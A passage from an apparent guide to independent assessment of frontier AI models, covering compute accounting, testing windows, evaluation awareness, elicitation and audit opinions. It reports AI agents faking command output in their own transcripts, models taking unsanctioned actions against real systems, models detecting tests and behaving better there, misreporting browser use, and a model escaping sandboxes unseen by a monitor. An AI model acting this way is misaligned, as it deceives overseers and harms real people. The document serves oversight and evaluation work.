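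A developer can select the wrong transcripts for an assessor without trying to hide anything. In the Hugging Face investigation, the transcripts that OpenAI first selected contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. The investigators found the gap through a random sample of messages. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those to a transcript they had been given. OpenAI's more detailed search found six. Once the investigators had a nearly complete set, they learned that some agents had successfully faked the output of commands in their own transcripts.

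A random sample can also miss incidents if the list it is drawn from is incomplete. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by using AI to search about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts, which the company noticed in August while gathering material for METR. The missed transcripts contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

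So METR's involvement helped expose an incident before METR had read the transcripts. An assessor should ask how the developer compiled the list, then check the list against a separate record, as the Hugging Face investigators did.

### Looking for undisclosed models

A developer could give an assessor full access to one model and never mention another. To check for this, the assessor can use compute accounting, which compares the total computing power available to the developer with the uses it has declared, a kind of check that TÜV never made at PIP.

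Suppose a developer had 100 million chip-hours in a quarter. Its records assign 60 million to serving customers, 25 million to training disclosed models and 10 million to experiments, which leaves 5 million unexplained. If a model like the one under assessment takes 4 million chip-hours to train, the developer could have used the unexplained hours to train another one. If it takes 20 million, the developer could not have done that, but it could still have fine-tuned a copy of an existing model to remove its safeguards.

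The figure for total computing use should come from a source that the developer cannot easily edit, such as a cloud provider's bills. The assessor should also inspect some declared jobs at random, because a developer could label a training run as customer service. Brundage and colleagues warn that compute accounting is technically difficult and that auditors at the lower levels will probably have to take claims about computing on trust. A gap between the total and the declared jobs may mean that the developer is deceiving the assessor or that it has lost track of what its staff are running, and both are worth reporting.

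### What to conclude when the developer refuses access

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to make "adverse inferences" when a developer refuses access without a good reason. They cite two standards for financial auditors, ISA 705 and the PCAOB's AS 3105, which are milder than the phrase suggests. An auditor who cannot get enough evidence must qualify the opinion or, in serious cases, decline to give one. The auditor cannot state that the accounts are wrong without evidence of it.

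A developer's refusal to give access is more suspicious when refusals are rare. Suppose that one developer in five has a serious problem, and that 60% of those with a problem refuse to show their incident logs, compared with 20% of the others. A refusal then raises the chance of a problem from 20% to about 43%. If nearly everyone refuses, with rates of 90% among developers with a problem and 80% among the others, a refusal raises the chance only to about 22%. Standard contracts that make access normal would therefore also make refusals more informative.

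If the developer refuses access to the incident log, the assessor should offer a less intrusive option, such as watching an employee search it, before drawing any conclusion. If the developer refuses that too, the report should state what the assessor asked for, what reason the developer gave and which claims remain unsupported. An assessor who never saw the log should not write that they "found no evidence" of undisclosed incidents.

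### How long testing takes

The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which helps developers comply with EU law, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. According to Charnock and colleagues, outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both released in 2025, had about a week.

In one to three weeks, evaluators can run existing tests and try well-known ways round the safeguards. They usually can't design new tests, build the software a model needs to work as an agent, or repeat tests that went wrong. Short windows therefore make clean reports more likely, because the problems that take longest to find go unreported. Apollo Research, for example, was concerned that Claude Sonnet 4.5's low rate of deception might partly reflect the model's awareness that it was being tested, and a week leaves little time to check this.

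The Hugging Face investigators had the same difficulty. After their first visit, they told OpenAI that they could not draw confident conclusions, partly because they had received the full set of messages late on the last day. They got more time only because OpenAI invited them back.

Longer windows have drawbacks too. They take up more of the developer's staff time and may delay a release. The developer may also change the model while the assessor is still testing it, so the assessor should repeat the most important tests on the final version.

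#### Six weeks in the invented case

The developer in the invented case has six weeks until release, or 30 working days. If it has already chosen its assessor, the schedule could look like this:

| Working days | Work |
|---|---|
| 1–5 | Sign the contract, set up secure access and obtain the full list of records |
| 6–25 | Test the model with and without safeguards, fine-tune it, read sampled incident records and interview staff |
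| 26–30 | Repeat key tests on the release version, let the developer correct factual errors and finish the report |

This allows exactly 20 days for testing. If the developer still has to test candidates for the assessor's role, or delivers the model a week late, the assessor will have less time than the Code's minimum. The contract should provide that late access either delays the release or narrows what the report claims.

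The $2 million annual fee would probably cover an AAL-2 audit, but six weeks is too short for one. The developer could release the model after an AAL-1 audit and let the assessor continue towards AAL-2, as long as the first report states its level plainly. The assessor can start interviews and review incident records at once, because neither depends on the finished model. If early tests suggest that the model is close to a dangerous capability, the developer should delay the release, because an AAL-1 audit cannot detect abilities that appear only under sophisticated elicitation.

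### When a finding expires

Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. A developer can change a model's standing instructions, filters or tools without changing the model itself. Assessors should therefore state which model version, safety settings and form of release each finding applies to, and the finding should lapse when any condition it depends on changes.

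How long a finding stays valid depends on what it is about. A finding about what the unprotected model can do still holds if the developer changes the filters, but not after further training. A finding that the filters block dangerous requests no longer holds once the developer relaxes them. Tests of a model in a chat window don't cover the same model once it can run code. Findings about how managers decide on releases last longer, and Brundage and colleagues suggest reviewing such matters once or twice a year.

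There is no agreement on how large a change to an AI system must be before it requires a new assessment. The developer should not decide this alone, since it benefits from calling every change minor. It could report all changes of certain kinds and let the assessor decide which ones require a new assessment. To catch unreported changes, the assessor can periodically send the same prompts to the tested and released versions and compare the answers statistically.

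A finding can also go out of date even if the developer changes nothing, such as when someone publishes a new jailbreak or builds better software for running the model as an agent. Every finding therefore needs an expiry date as well as a list of conditions. In the invented case, a sensible limit would be six months, or until the developer retrains the model if that happens sooner.

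## Testing for real danger instead of completing a checklist

An assessor with good access and enough time may still only check that the developer followed a list of steps. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed official emissions tests for years while polluting far more than the law allowed, because the test was predictable and the cars' software could detect it. AI models can now detect many tests too, usually without having been designed to. If a model detects a test, behaving well in it is weak evidence that the model will behave well in use.

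### Why assessors drift towards checklists

A junior employee can confirm in an afternoon that a policy exists, but specialists may need weeks to find out what the model will really do. An assessor that charges a fixed fee therefore makes more profit by using a checklist.

Checklists also protect the assessor. If a model later causes harm, an assessor who completed every item on an accepted list can claim to have done what the profession expects, while one who skipped an item to follow a hunch has to defend that decision. The parties who rely on assessments also push assessors towards checklists. An insurer comparing five developers, for example, would like five scores on the same scale because essays are hard to compare.

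A checklist item may start as a good test and get worse with use. The assessor repeats it each year so that the results are comparable, and the developer learns what to prepare. After a while the item mainly measures that preparation. Brundage and colleagues count becoming a "checkbox exercise" among the most urgent problems that AI auditing has to avoid.

Checklists are still useful for things people forget under time pressure, such as checking that the tested model is the one on sale. They work best when preparing for the check achieves what the check is meant to achieve. For example, a developer can prepare for an inspection of its logs by keeping complete logs, which is what the inspector wants. But if it prepares for a test of dangerous behaviour by training its model on the test questions, the test becomes useless.

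### How Volkswagen's cars passed

The official US emissions test takes place on rollers in a laboratory and follows a published schedule of speeds. According to the notice of violation from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), Volkswagen's software detected the test from the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. On rollers, for example, the wheels can turn for many minutes while nobody touches the steering wheel.

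When the readings matched a test, the software turned the emissions controls fully on. In normal driving it made them less effective, and the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal standard, according to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. These gases irritate the lungs and help form smog. *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, a release from California's air regulator, CARB, gives the affected model years as 2009 to 2015. Automotive Fleet's *VW, Audi Diesels Circumvented Clean-Air Regs* (2015) reported that the allegations covered about 482,000 cars.

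Researchers at West Virginia University, working with the non-profit International Council on Clean Transportation, exposed the problem by measuring cars' emissions with portable equipment on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times, though both had passed in the laboratory. A third car, from another manufacturer, mostly stayed within the limit on the road, so faulty equipment was an unlikely explanation.

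The researchers published their results in 2014. After regulators demanded an explanation, Volkswagen admitted in September 2015 that the cars had a second engine calibration meant to run only during certification tests, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*. *EPA Will Road Test All New Vehicles to Check Emissions* (2015) reports that the EPA then stopped relying on laboratory tests alone and told manufacturers it would add checks for such software.

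The researchers only had to measure the cars on the road, and didn't need to know about Volkswagen's software. More laboratory tests would just have produced more passes. AI assessors can't copy this method completely, because using an untested model on real systems may cause the harm they are trying to prevent. They also have no equivalent of Volkswagen's code to look for, since a model can learn during training to tell tests from real use without an engineer programming it to do so.

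### How to assess a dangerous capability

Suppose an assessor has to find out whether a model would let an amateur criminal shut down a hospital's computers and demand a ransom. The numbers in this example are invented.

#### The harm scenario and the threshold

The assessor first writes a scenario describing who the attacker is, what skills and money they have, and which stages the attack involves. Without a scenario, assessors tend to use whatever test already exists, such as quiz questions about hacking. The scenario also helps the assessor decide which stages to concentrate on. If amateurs can already buy stolen passwords, a model that helps them get into the network adds little danger, and the test should focus on the later stages where they usually fail, such as destroying the backups.

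The assessor sets the threshold before anyone sees a result. Here the model counts as dangerous if amateurs using it complete the attack on at least 25% of realistic practice networks. If the assessor waits until the score is in, the developer will have a strong interest in a threshold just above that score. The assessor should also decide in advance how to treat an uncertain result, for instance by clearing the model only if the whole 95% confidence interval lies below 25%.

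#### Elicitation

The assessor then tries to get the best performance from the model by using a version that does not refuse, good software for running commands, fine-tuning and plenty of computing time. The assessor records the score after each day's work and stops when it no longer rises. If the score was still rising on the last day, the assessor has not found the model's limit and should report that. The amateurs in the trial should get the best set-up that the specialists found, because criminals share their set-ups.

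Someone also has to check whether the model failed on purpose. Reading its written reasoning helps less than it used to, because models can do more without writing anything down. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese technology site's account of tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models AISI had tested earlier was about six minutes.

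#### Comparison with people

A success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how people do on the same task. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on tests of more than 30 systems in areas such as hacking, chemistry and biology, compares AI performance with that of human experts. In the hospital example, the assessor gives the same practice networks to three groups.

| Group | Attacks completed |
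|---|---|
| Amateurs with a search engine | 1 of 30 |
| Amateurs with the model | 6 of 30 |
| Professional security testers | 15 of 30 |

The difference between the two amateur groups' results measures the danger that the model adds. The professionals' results show whether the task is realistic, because testers can learn little about the model from a network that no professional can break into.

The risk from biological weapons is harder to test this way, since nobody is allowed to carry out the full task. Assessors can use a harmless organism that requires similar techniques, but they must then argue that success with it predicts success with a dangerous one.

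#### Uncertainty and conclusion

Amateurs with the model succeeded 20% of the time, which is below the threshold. But with only 30 attempts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 8% to 39%, so the assessor cannot clear the model under the rule set in advance. The evidence that the model helps at all is also inconclusive, because chance alone would produce a gap at least this large between the two groups of amateurs about 10% of the time.

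The assessor could not rule out the danger, although a checklist with the item "hacking test completed" would have shown a pass. The developer can pay for a larger trial or treat the model as dangerous until it has better evidence.

### How to assess misalignment

To find out what a model tends to do without being told to, the assessor starts with similar steps. The assessor describes the behaviour and the setting precisely, for instance a model deleting the logs of its own actions during routine maintenance. Failed attempts should count too, because the next attempt may succeed. The assessor also sets the highest tolerable rate of the behaviour, based partly on how often people will use the model.

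The assessor then builds situations in which the model is not told to misbehave but has an opportunity to, and perhaps a reason, such as a target it cannot reach honestly. AISI does this by simulating an AI company using models for its own safety research. Working with Anthropic, it tested whether pre-release versions of Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 would sabotage that research.

Such tests are good for discovering a problem but poor for estimating how common it is. If a model misbehaves in 1 of 50 deliberately tempting situations, its rate in ordinary use could be far lower than 2%, or higher if ordinary users create temptations that the assessor did not think of.

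#### Replaying real conversations

To estimate how often a model will misbehave, an assessor needs to test it in situations that resemble real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) describes a method OpenAI developed for this. Researchers take real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message and have the new model write the next reply. An AI grader looks for misbehaviour in these replies to forecast the rate after release. Once the model is released, the same grader checks the forecast against real use.

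Across 60 comparisons from three releases, forecast and actual rates were strongly correlated (r = 0.91). When a behaviour's rate rose or fell by at least half, the forecasts got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 for a standard set of difficult prompts. But for GPT-5.4 the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that nothing had changed since the previous model. They also badly underestimated "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2.

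Outside assessors usually can't get these conversations because they are private, as OpenAI acknowledges. Williams and colleagues therefore tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. That is accurate enough to notice a large change for the worse. An assessor who needs more precision could run the test on the developer's servers and see only the results.

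### What it means to find nothing

Suppose the assessor runs 300 trials and sees no bad act. By the same reasoning as for planted faults, the highest rate of bad acts that *n* clean trials leave open, with 95% confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

For 300 trials this is just under 1%. A model with that rate would still commit about 10,000 bad acts in a million uses.

| Clean trials | Highest rate not ruled out | Bad acts this allows in a million uses |
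|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

Rare disasters are therefore very hard to rule out by counting clean trials. The calculation also assumes that the assessor notices every bad act. If the tool that reads the records catches only 80% of them, 300 clean trials cannot rule out a rate as high as about 1.25%. Like planted faults, the trials must also differ from one another. Ten situations repeated 30 times each may amount to only ten trials, which cannot rule out a rate as high as 26%.

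Above all, the result applies to real use only if the model behaves the same way there as in the test. Volkswagen's diesel cars would have passed 300 laboratory tests out of 300, because their software detected when they were being tested and fully turned on the emissions controls only then.

### Whether models know when someone is testing them

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably in a test. In December 2026, AISI warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. In one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs that it might be in an alignment evaluation. 凤凰网科技 reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

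Other models can also tell tests from real conversations. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models a mixture of test records and real conversations. Given one of each, the models would pick out the test 76% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. Each company's newest model did better than its older ones. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports research which found that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to near the American level within a few months.

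Models may recognise a test and not mention it. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2, when asked, labelled at least 98.9% of records from every kind of traditional test as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. It relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Yet in tests for scheming, it wrote in its reasoning only 27% of the time that it was in an alignment evaluation, and in ordinary ability tests it never did. An assessor who searches the reasoning for the word "test" will therefore miss many cases where the model could tell it was being tested.

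In the worst case, a model's awareness that it may be in a test makes most of the evidence useless. Suppose a model suspects a test in 96% of 300 runs and always behaves well when it does. Only the other 12 runs are evidence of how it behaves in use, and if all 12 are clean, the rate of bad behaviour in such runs could still be as high as 22%. The AISI figure alone does not show that Mythos 5.2 is like this, since a model can consider that it may be in a test and still act as it otherwise would.

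#### Whether it changes what they do

The evidence on this is mixed, and the effect does not always make models look safer. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar real work at OpenAI, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation did not significantly change its score. Telling it the evaluation's real purpose moved the score substantially in one direction, and telling it a wrong purpose moved the score in the other. For example, a model that mistakes a test of caution for a test of perseverance might ignore a warning that it would obey in real work.

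Some newer models do seem to behave differently when told they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick experiment, which it calls tentative. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% when it was told that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, hardly changed, from 57% to 53%.

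Anthropic has looked inside its models for the same effect. By its own measure, Mythos 5.2's belief that it was being tested shaped a real choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company hardly estimates how this belief changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. The objection is fair, because readers can't correct for a bias of unknown size and direction.

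### What an assessor can still conclude

An assessor who sees a model complete a genuine task can conclude that it has that ability, even if the model knows it is being tested. Knowing about the test does not help a model fake a working attack, although the assessor has to check that it did not cheat.

Bad behaviour in a test also remains strong evidence. In July 2026 AISI ran hacking exercises with internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues reproduced the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it acknowledged, when asked directly,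 that an attack would harm real people.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators count misbehaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A developer can't dismiss this evidence by saying that the model misbehaved only because it thought nothing was real if the model can make the same mistake in real use, as Mythos 5 did.

The assessor can also test what a misaligned model could do without being caught. AISI told models to break out of simulated sandboxes, which are closed-off computer environments, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release Mythos 5.2 without its safeguards escaped unnoticed in 45% of its attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly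 every escape that needed the most complicated steps. The developer can use results like these to decide which defences to strengthen, whether or not the model would ever try to escape on its own.

Replayed conversations give some evidence about ordinary behaviour, because models rarely recognise them as tests. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of them as tests, about the same share as for real use. They are less useful for rare, high-stakes situations, because a safe test never includes a real opportunity to do serious damage, and a capable model could notice this.

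Good behaviour in tests that a model recognises as tests does not support a claim that the model is aligned. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator who declined to give any assessment of a frontier model because the model mentioned being in a test so often. Refusing was better than issuing a reassuring report, but the evaluator could also have reported any bad behaviour it saw and explained why the good behaviour was weak evidence of alignment.

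### Practices that resist checklist drift

#### Unannounced and changing tests

Assessors should keep some tests secret from the developer and replace any it has seen. They should also test the system after release, through ordinary customer accounts that the developer cannot identify as theirs. This is the closest AI equivalent of testing a car on the road or inspecting a factory unannounced.

Before relying on a new test, the assessor can use the publicly available *EvalDetectBench* to check whether the model can tell the test from real use. But Li and colleagues found that questions chosen because they revealed one model's awareness of being tested could work little better than chance on another, so they choose a new set for each model.

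#### Freedom to widen the scope

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants outside evaluators to work inside developers with the same access as employees. It would gain from this change because it is trying to become such an evaluator, but it is right about the timing. If a developer doesn't embed evaluators, the contract can still let the assessor follow a problem into earlier versions, training records or internal use without renegotiating.

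#### Adversarial testers

The team should include at least one person whose only job is to prove the others wrong. Before testing starts, this person describes how a dangerous model could pass every planned test, and the team changes the plan. During testing, the person looks for failures the plan doesn't cover. Since people in this role may exaggerate what they find, a colleague should reproduce any serious failure before it goes into the report. The team can check whether the role is working by planting faults and seeing whether the person finds them.

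#### Written reasons

For every conclusion, the assessor should write down the evidence, the best alternative explanation and what result would have changed their mind. "The model refused 300 dangerous requests" only reports the result of a test. An assessor who also has to explain why that result makes the model safe to release will notice weaknesses in the test, such as that the requests were all in English or that the model had seen similar ones in training.

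An assessor's reasons are easier to check when they come with forecasts. For example, the assessor could predict fewer than five cases of a certain behaviour per 100,000 conversations, and the developer could publish the actual rate three months after release.

### The case against free judgement

All this gives assessors more discretion, which has drawbacks. Two good teams may choose different tests and reach opposite verdicts on the same model, and a developer could then hire whichever team tends to be lenient. Those who rely on the assessments would find it harder to compare models. Earlier evidence from factory audits shows that the number of reported violations depends on who is on the team.

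Discretion also exposes the assessor to pressure. If the assessor chose a test that no standard requires, an unhappy developer can call it unreasonable, offer an easier one or point out that last year's assessor didn't need it. The assessor can't reply that the test is mandatory. A junior tester facing a large client may find it hard to insist without a rule to cite.

These are good reasons to keep a fixed core, with thresholds that nobody can change after seeing the results. Brundage and colleagues similarly want a standard process in which auditors remain free to choose their methods and adjust the scope. Assessors should be free to add tests but should need a published reason to drop one. A regulator could measure how inconsistent the results are by having two teams separately assess a few of the same models, and publish how often they disagree. Some disagreement is worth accepting, because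 assessors who all run the same predictable test can agree on a wrong result.

In the invented case of the developer with six weeks until release, the assessor has 20 days for testing. It could spend 12 on the fixed core and keep eight for whatever looks most worrying after the first results. The contract should protect those eight days, since they are the easiest to cut when the model arrives late.

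## Reporting the findings so that someone acts on them

An assessor can test a model well and then waste the work by writing a vague report, or by sending a clear one to people who have no reason to act on it. Financial auditors state their conclusions in strictly defined terms, and AI assessors could adopt most of them. But the public often misunderstands those terms, and even a clear conclusion does not oblige anyone to fix the problems the assessor found.

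### What the report should contain

Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to cover scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. The following parts matter most to a relying party.

| Part | What to include |
|---|---|
| Scope | The model version, the risks tested, and the risks left out with the reason for each |
| Access | What the assessor saw, what the developer refused and the reason it gave |
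| Methods | How the assessor drew out the model's best performance, who chose the samples and how long testing took |
| Confidence | The assurance level, and a range of uncertainty for each important number |
| Conclusion | An answer on each claim tested, with any reservations |
| Dissent | Specialists' disagreements with the lead assessor, and the developer's objections with the assessor's reply |
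| Expiry | A date, and the changes that would end the finding sooner |

Few reports on AI come close to this. *Audit Cards* (2025) scored 20 evaluation reports, some by developers and some by outsiders, on how fully they described the work, not on the quality of the testing. Only 7 specified what resources the evaluators had, such as model access, computing power and time, so a reader of the other 13 could not tell a hurried test from a thorough one. Twelve described the evaluators' expertise, but only three described their backgrounds, which a reader needs to judge possible bias. Reports also rarely explained when their findings would become obsolete.

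Some details are too dangerous to publish. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, recommends that developers give these details to an independent third party, such as a government institute, and include a statement from it in the public report. Brundage and colleagues would similarly give the full audit report to the board, the relevant executives and in some cases regulators, and give the public a summary that the auditor confirms is fair. The summary should state the full report's conclusion in the same words, to avoid repeating Arthur Andersen's failure at Waste Management.

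### The four grades of opinion

Under the PCAOB's *AS 3101*, an auditor who gives an unqualified opinion concludes that the accounts as a whole are fair in all material respects. The PCAOB's *AS 3105* sets out the three alternatives: a qualified opinion, an adverse opinion and a disclaimer. The international standard, reproduced in IRBA's *ISA 705 Revised*, has the same three.

Suppose the developer in the invented case described earlier claims that amateurs using its model without safeguards would complete the hospital ransom attack on fewer than 25% of realistic practice networks. The assessor has run a larger trial, with 120 attempts.

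| Opinion | Meaning for company accounts | Sample conclusion on the AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Unqualified | The accounts are fair | "In our opinion, the claim is correct for version 1.0. Amateurs completed 12 of 120 attacks (10%; 95% confidence interval 5% to 17%)." |
| Qualified | The accounts are fair except for a stated matter | "In our opinion, the claim is correct for version 1.0, except for any higher success rate we might have found on networks with medical devices, which we could not reproduce safely." |
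| Adverse | The accounts are not fair | "In our opinion, the claim is false for version 1.0. Amateurs completed 48 of 120 attacks (40%; 95% confidence interval 31% to 49%)." |
| Disclaimer | The auditor gives no opinion | "We give no opinion on the claim, because the developer refused us the version without safeguards." |

Below each conclusion, the assessor would add: "This is a limited-assurance (AAL-1) conclusion. It expires in six months, or sooner if the developer retrains the model."

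The PCAOB's rules on wording prevent auditors from softening bad news in several ways. A qualified opinion must use "except" or "exception", because the PCAOB considers phrases such as "subject to" neither clear nor forceful enough. If the client significantly restricts the audit, the auditor should ordinarily disclaim an opinion. An auditor who believes the accounts are materially wrong may not disclaim and must give a qualified or adverse opinion. A disclaimer may not list the work the auditor did, since a long list could distract readers from the missing opinion, but it must disclose any other reservations. An AI assessor that disclaims an opinion should likewise report any dangerous behaviour it saw.

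The smaller trial described earlier had only 30 attempts, so its confidence interval is too wide to support either an unqualified or an adverse opinion. The assessor should disclaim an opinion and give the wide interval as the reason.

AI assessors will usually examine several risks, and a developer may quote only the best result. The PCAOB bars auditors from approving individual items when they have given an adverse opinion or a disclaimer on the financial statements as a whole. A similar ban on reporting individual results would be too strict for AI, because a biosecurity official needs the biology result even if the system failed the hacking test. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) proposes a good compromise: the assessor rates each stage of a system's life from 1 to 4, and the lowest rating becomes the overall one. A rating of 1 means that the assessor had inadequate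 access, so a developer gains nothing by refusing access. But a system with inadequate access at one stage and a proven failure at another also gets a 1 overall, which hides the failure. The assessor should therefore print any proven failure next to the overall rating.

### What the public thinks an audit guarantees

Accountants have worried since the 1970s about the "expectation gap" between what the public expects of auditors and what auditors do. *Closing the expectation gap in audit* (2019), by the global accountants' association ACCA, reports a survey of 11,000 people in 11 countries. Only 34% chose the right description of an auditor's role, which is to give an opinion on whether the accounts are true and fair. The question was hard, because one of the wrong answers was that an auditor "verifies" that there are no material mistakes. It is more telling that 55% agreed that companies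 would not fail if auditors did their job properly, since a company with accurate accounts can still go bankrupt. People may make the same mistake about AI and assume that an audited model can't do serious harm.

*The audit expectation gap* (Quick, 2020) reviews decades of research, including a 1993 study by Porter in New Zealand. Porter attributed 34% of the expectation gap to unreasonable expectations, 16% to poor work by auditors, and 50% to standards that did not require things the public could reasonably expect. An AI assessor whose report disappoints people should therefore consider whether it tested too little before blaming them for misreading the report.

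Adding explanations to the report does not reliably bring readers' views closer to the auditors'. According to Quick, longer audit reports often do this on the points they address, but they can open new gaps on other points. *The ISA 700 Auditor's Report and the Audit Expectation Gap* (2012) describes a German experiment in which auditors and users read either a bare opinion or one with standard explanations of who is responsible for what. The explanations did not shrink the gap. In a survey of 189 people in Bangladesh, Akther, Moniruzzaman and Licerán Gutiérrez found that a revised report reduced part of the gap (*Does the Amended Audit Report Minimize the Audit Expectation Gap?*).

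An assessor should state the limits of a finding in the conclusion, not on an explanatory page at the back. Readers may take words such as "safe", "certified" and "passed" as a guarantee. After 300 clean trials, "the model could still misbehave up to 10,000 times in a million uses" is clearer than "the assessor found no evidence of misbehaviour".

The developer's use of the assessor's name in its own publications also needs limits. Quick cites a 2012 American study in which many investors wrongly believed that auditors had checked information outside the financial statements. If an assessor has tested one claim in a developer's 200-page report, the contract should require the developer to mark that claim and keep the assessor's name away from the others. The assessor could also show a draft to a few hospital buyers, ask what they think it promises, and rewrite it if they answer that the model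 is safe.

### Who can act on a finding, and who can ignore it

| Route | What it can achieve | Who can ignore the finding |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's board | Order a repair or delay a release | The directors, or executives if the board does not follow up |
| Regulator | Investigate, fine or impose conditions | The regulator, if it lacks staff or will; the developer, if the scheme is voluntary |
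| Customers | Refuse to buy, or cancel | Any customer who needs the model more than the repair |
| Insurers | Raise the premium or exclude a risk | A developer that can do without insurance or find a more lenient insurer |
| Publication | Inform everyone else and embarrass the developer | Anyone |
| Condition on release | Keep the model off the market until the developer repairs it | The developer, if it wrote the condition and can waive it |

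The White House accord relies on the first route. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that an independent committee of each company's board should receive the external auditor's reports and ensure that the company fixes the problems. This at least makes someone responsible for responding, but the accord creates no legal requirements, and President Trump described it as morally binding. A committee could make findings harder to ignore by requiring executives to answer each serious one in writing within 30 days. They would have to fix the problem, dispute it with evidence, or accept the risk under a named person's signature. The committee could then publish the number of overdue answers.

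A condition on release looks like the strongest route because it takes effect before customers are exposed. *US to evaluate upcoming models* reports that leading American companies have agreed to submit models to the government before release. That agreement would be much stronger if the companies also promised to wait for the results. However, Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, argues in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that release to the public is "no longer the important barrier for harm". The Hugging Face break-in supports his argument because it happened during OpenAI's own testing. Conditions should therefore also apply to risky internal steps, such as letting agents run unsupervised on the developer's research computers.

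Customers and insurers can act without a new law. A hospital's contract could let it cancel if the developer has no current unqualified conclusion on the risks that matter to the hospital. Brundage and colleagues want governments to include audits in their purchasing rules, which would affect developers more than any single hospital could.

### What developers did after real findings

In six hours, AISI developed a jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI updated the model's safeguards in response, but Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that a configuration problem prevented AISI from verifying the final version. A contract should therefore reserve time for a retest and guarantee the access it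 needs. Such access is practical, since in a separate test of biological safeguards OpenAI gave AISI unreleased prototypes and switched off some defences so that the team could probe others.

In 2025, Apollo Research advised against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4 because it schemed and deceived too readily in Apollo's tests. Anthropic published this advice and released a later version that it considered fixed. The advice was not binding, and Anthropic decided for itself whether the fix was good enough.

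Findings have also not always delayed a release. Anthropic released its upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024 even though the UK and US institutes had told it that the model's safeguards were weak.

A developer can also prevent findings by refusing the test. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. AISI received a pre-release version of the next model, Mythos 5.2, but only because Anthropic chose to provide it.

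Nobody knows how often third-party findings change safeguards, because developers and assessors have more reason to publicise findings that led to a fix than those that were ignored. Assessors could help fill this gap by listing every serious finding from past engagements, along with whether the developer fixed it and who checked.

### Terms the assessor needs

The developer should see a draft of the report, because assessors make mistakes. Brundage and colleagues want the developer to have set opportunities to correct facts and add evidence, and they want its objections recorded alongside the assessor's answers. In the invented case, five working days would be enough. The assessor decides what to change, and an arbitrator settles disputes over redactions so that the developer cannot delay the report by arguing.

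The assessor also needs the right to publish. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes two current arrangements. In one, evaluators may publish independently after the company reviews and possibly redacts their work. In the other, the company publishes its own summary of their findings, so it can choose what to highlight even though it has the most reason to hide problems.

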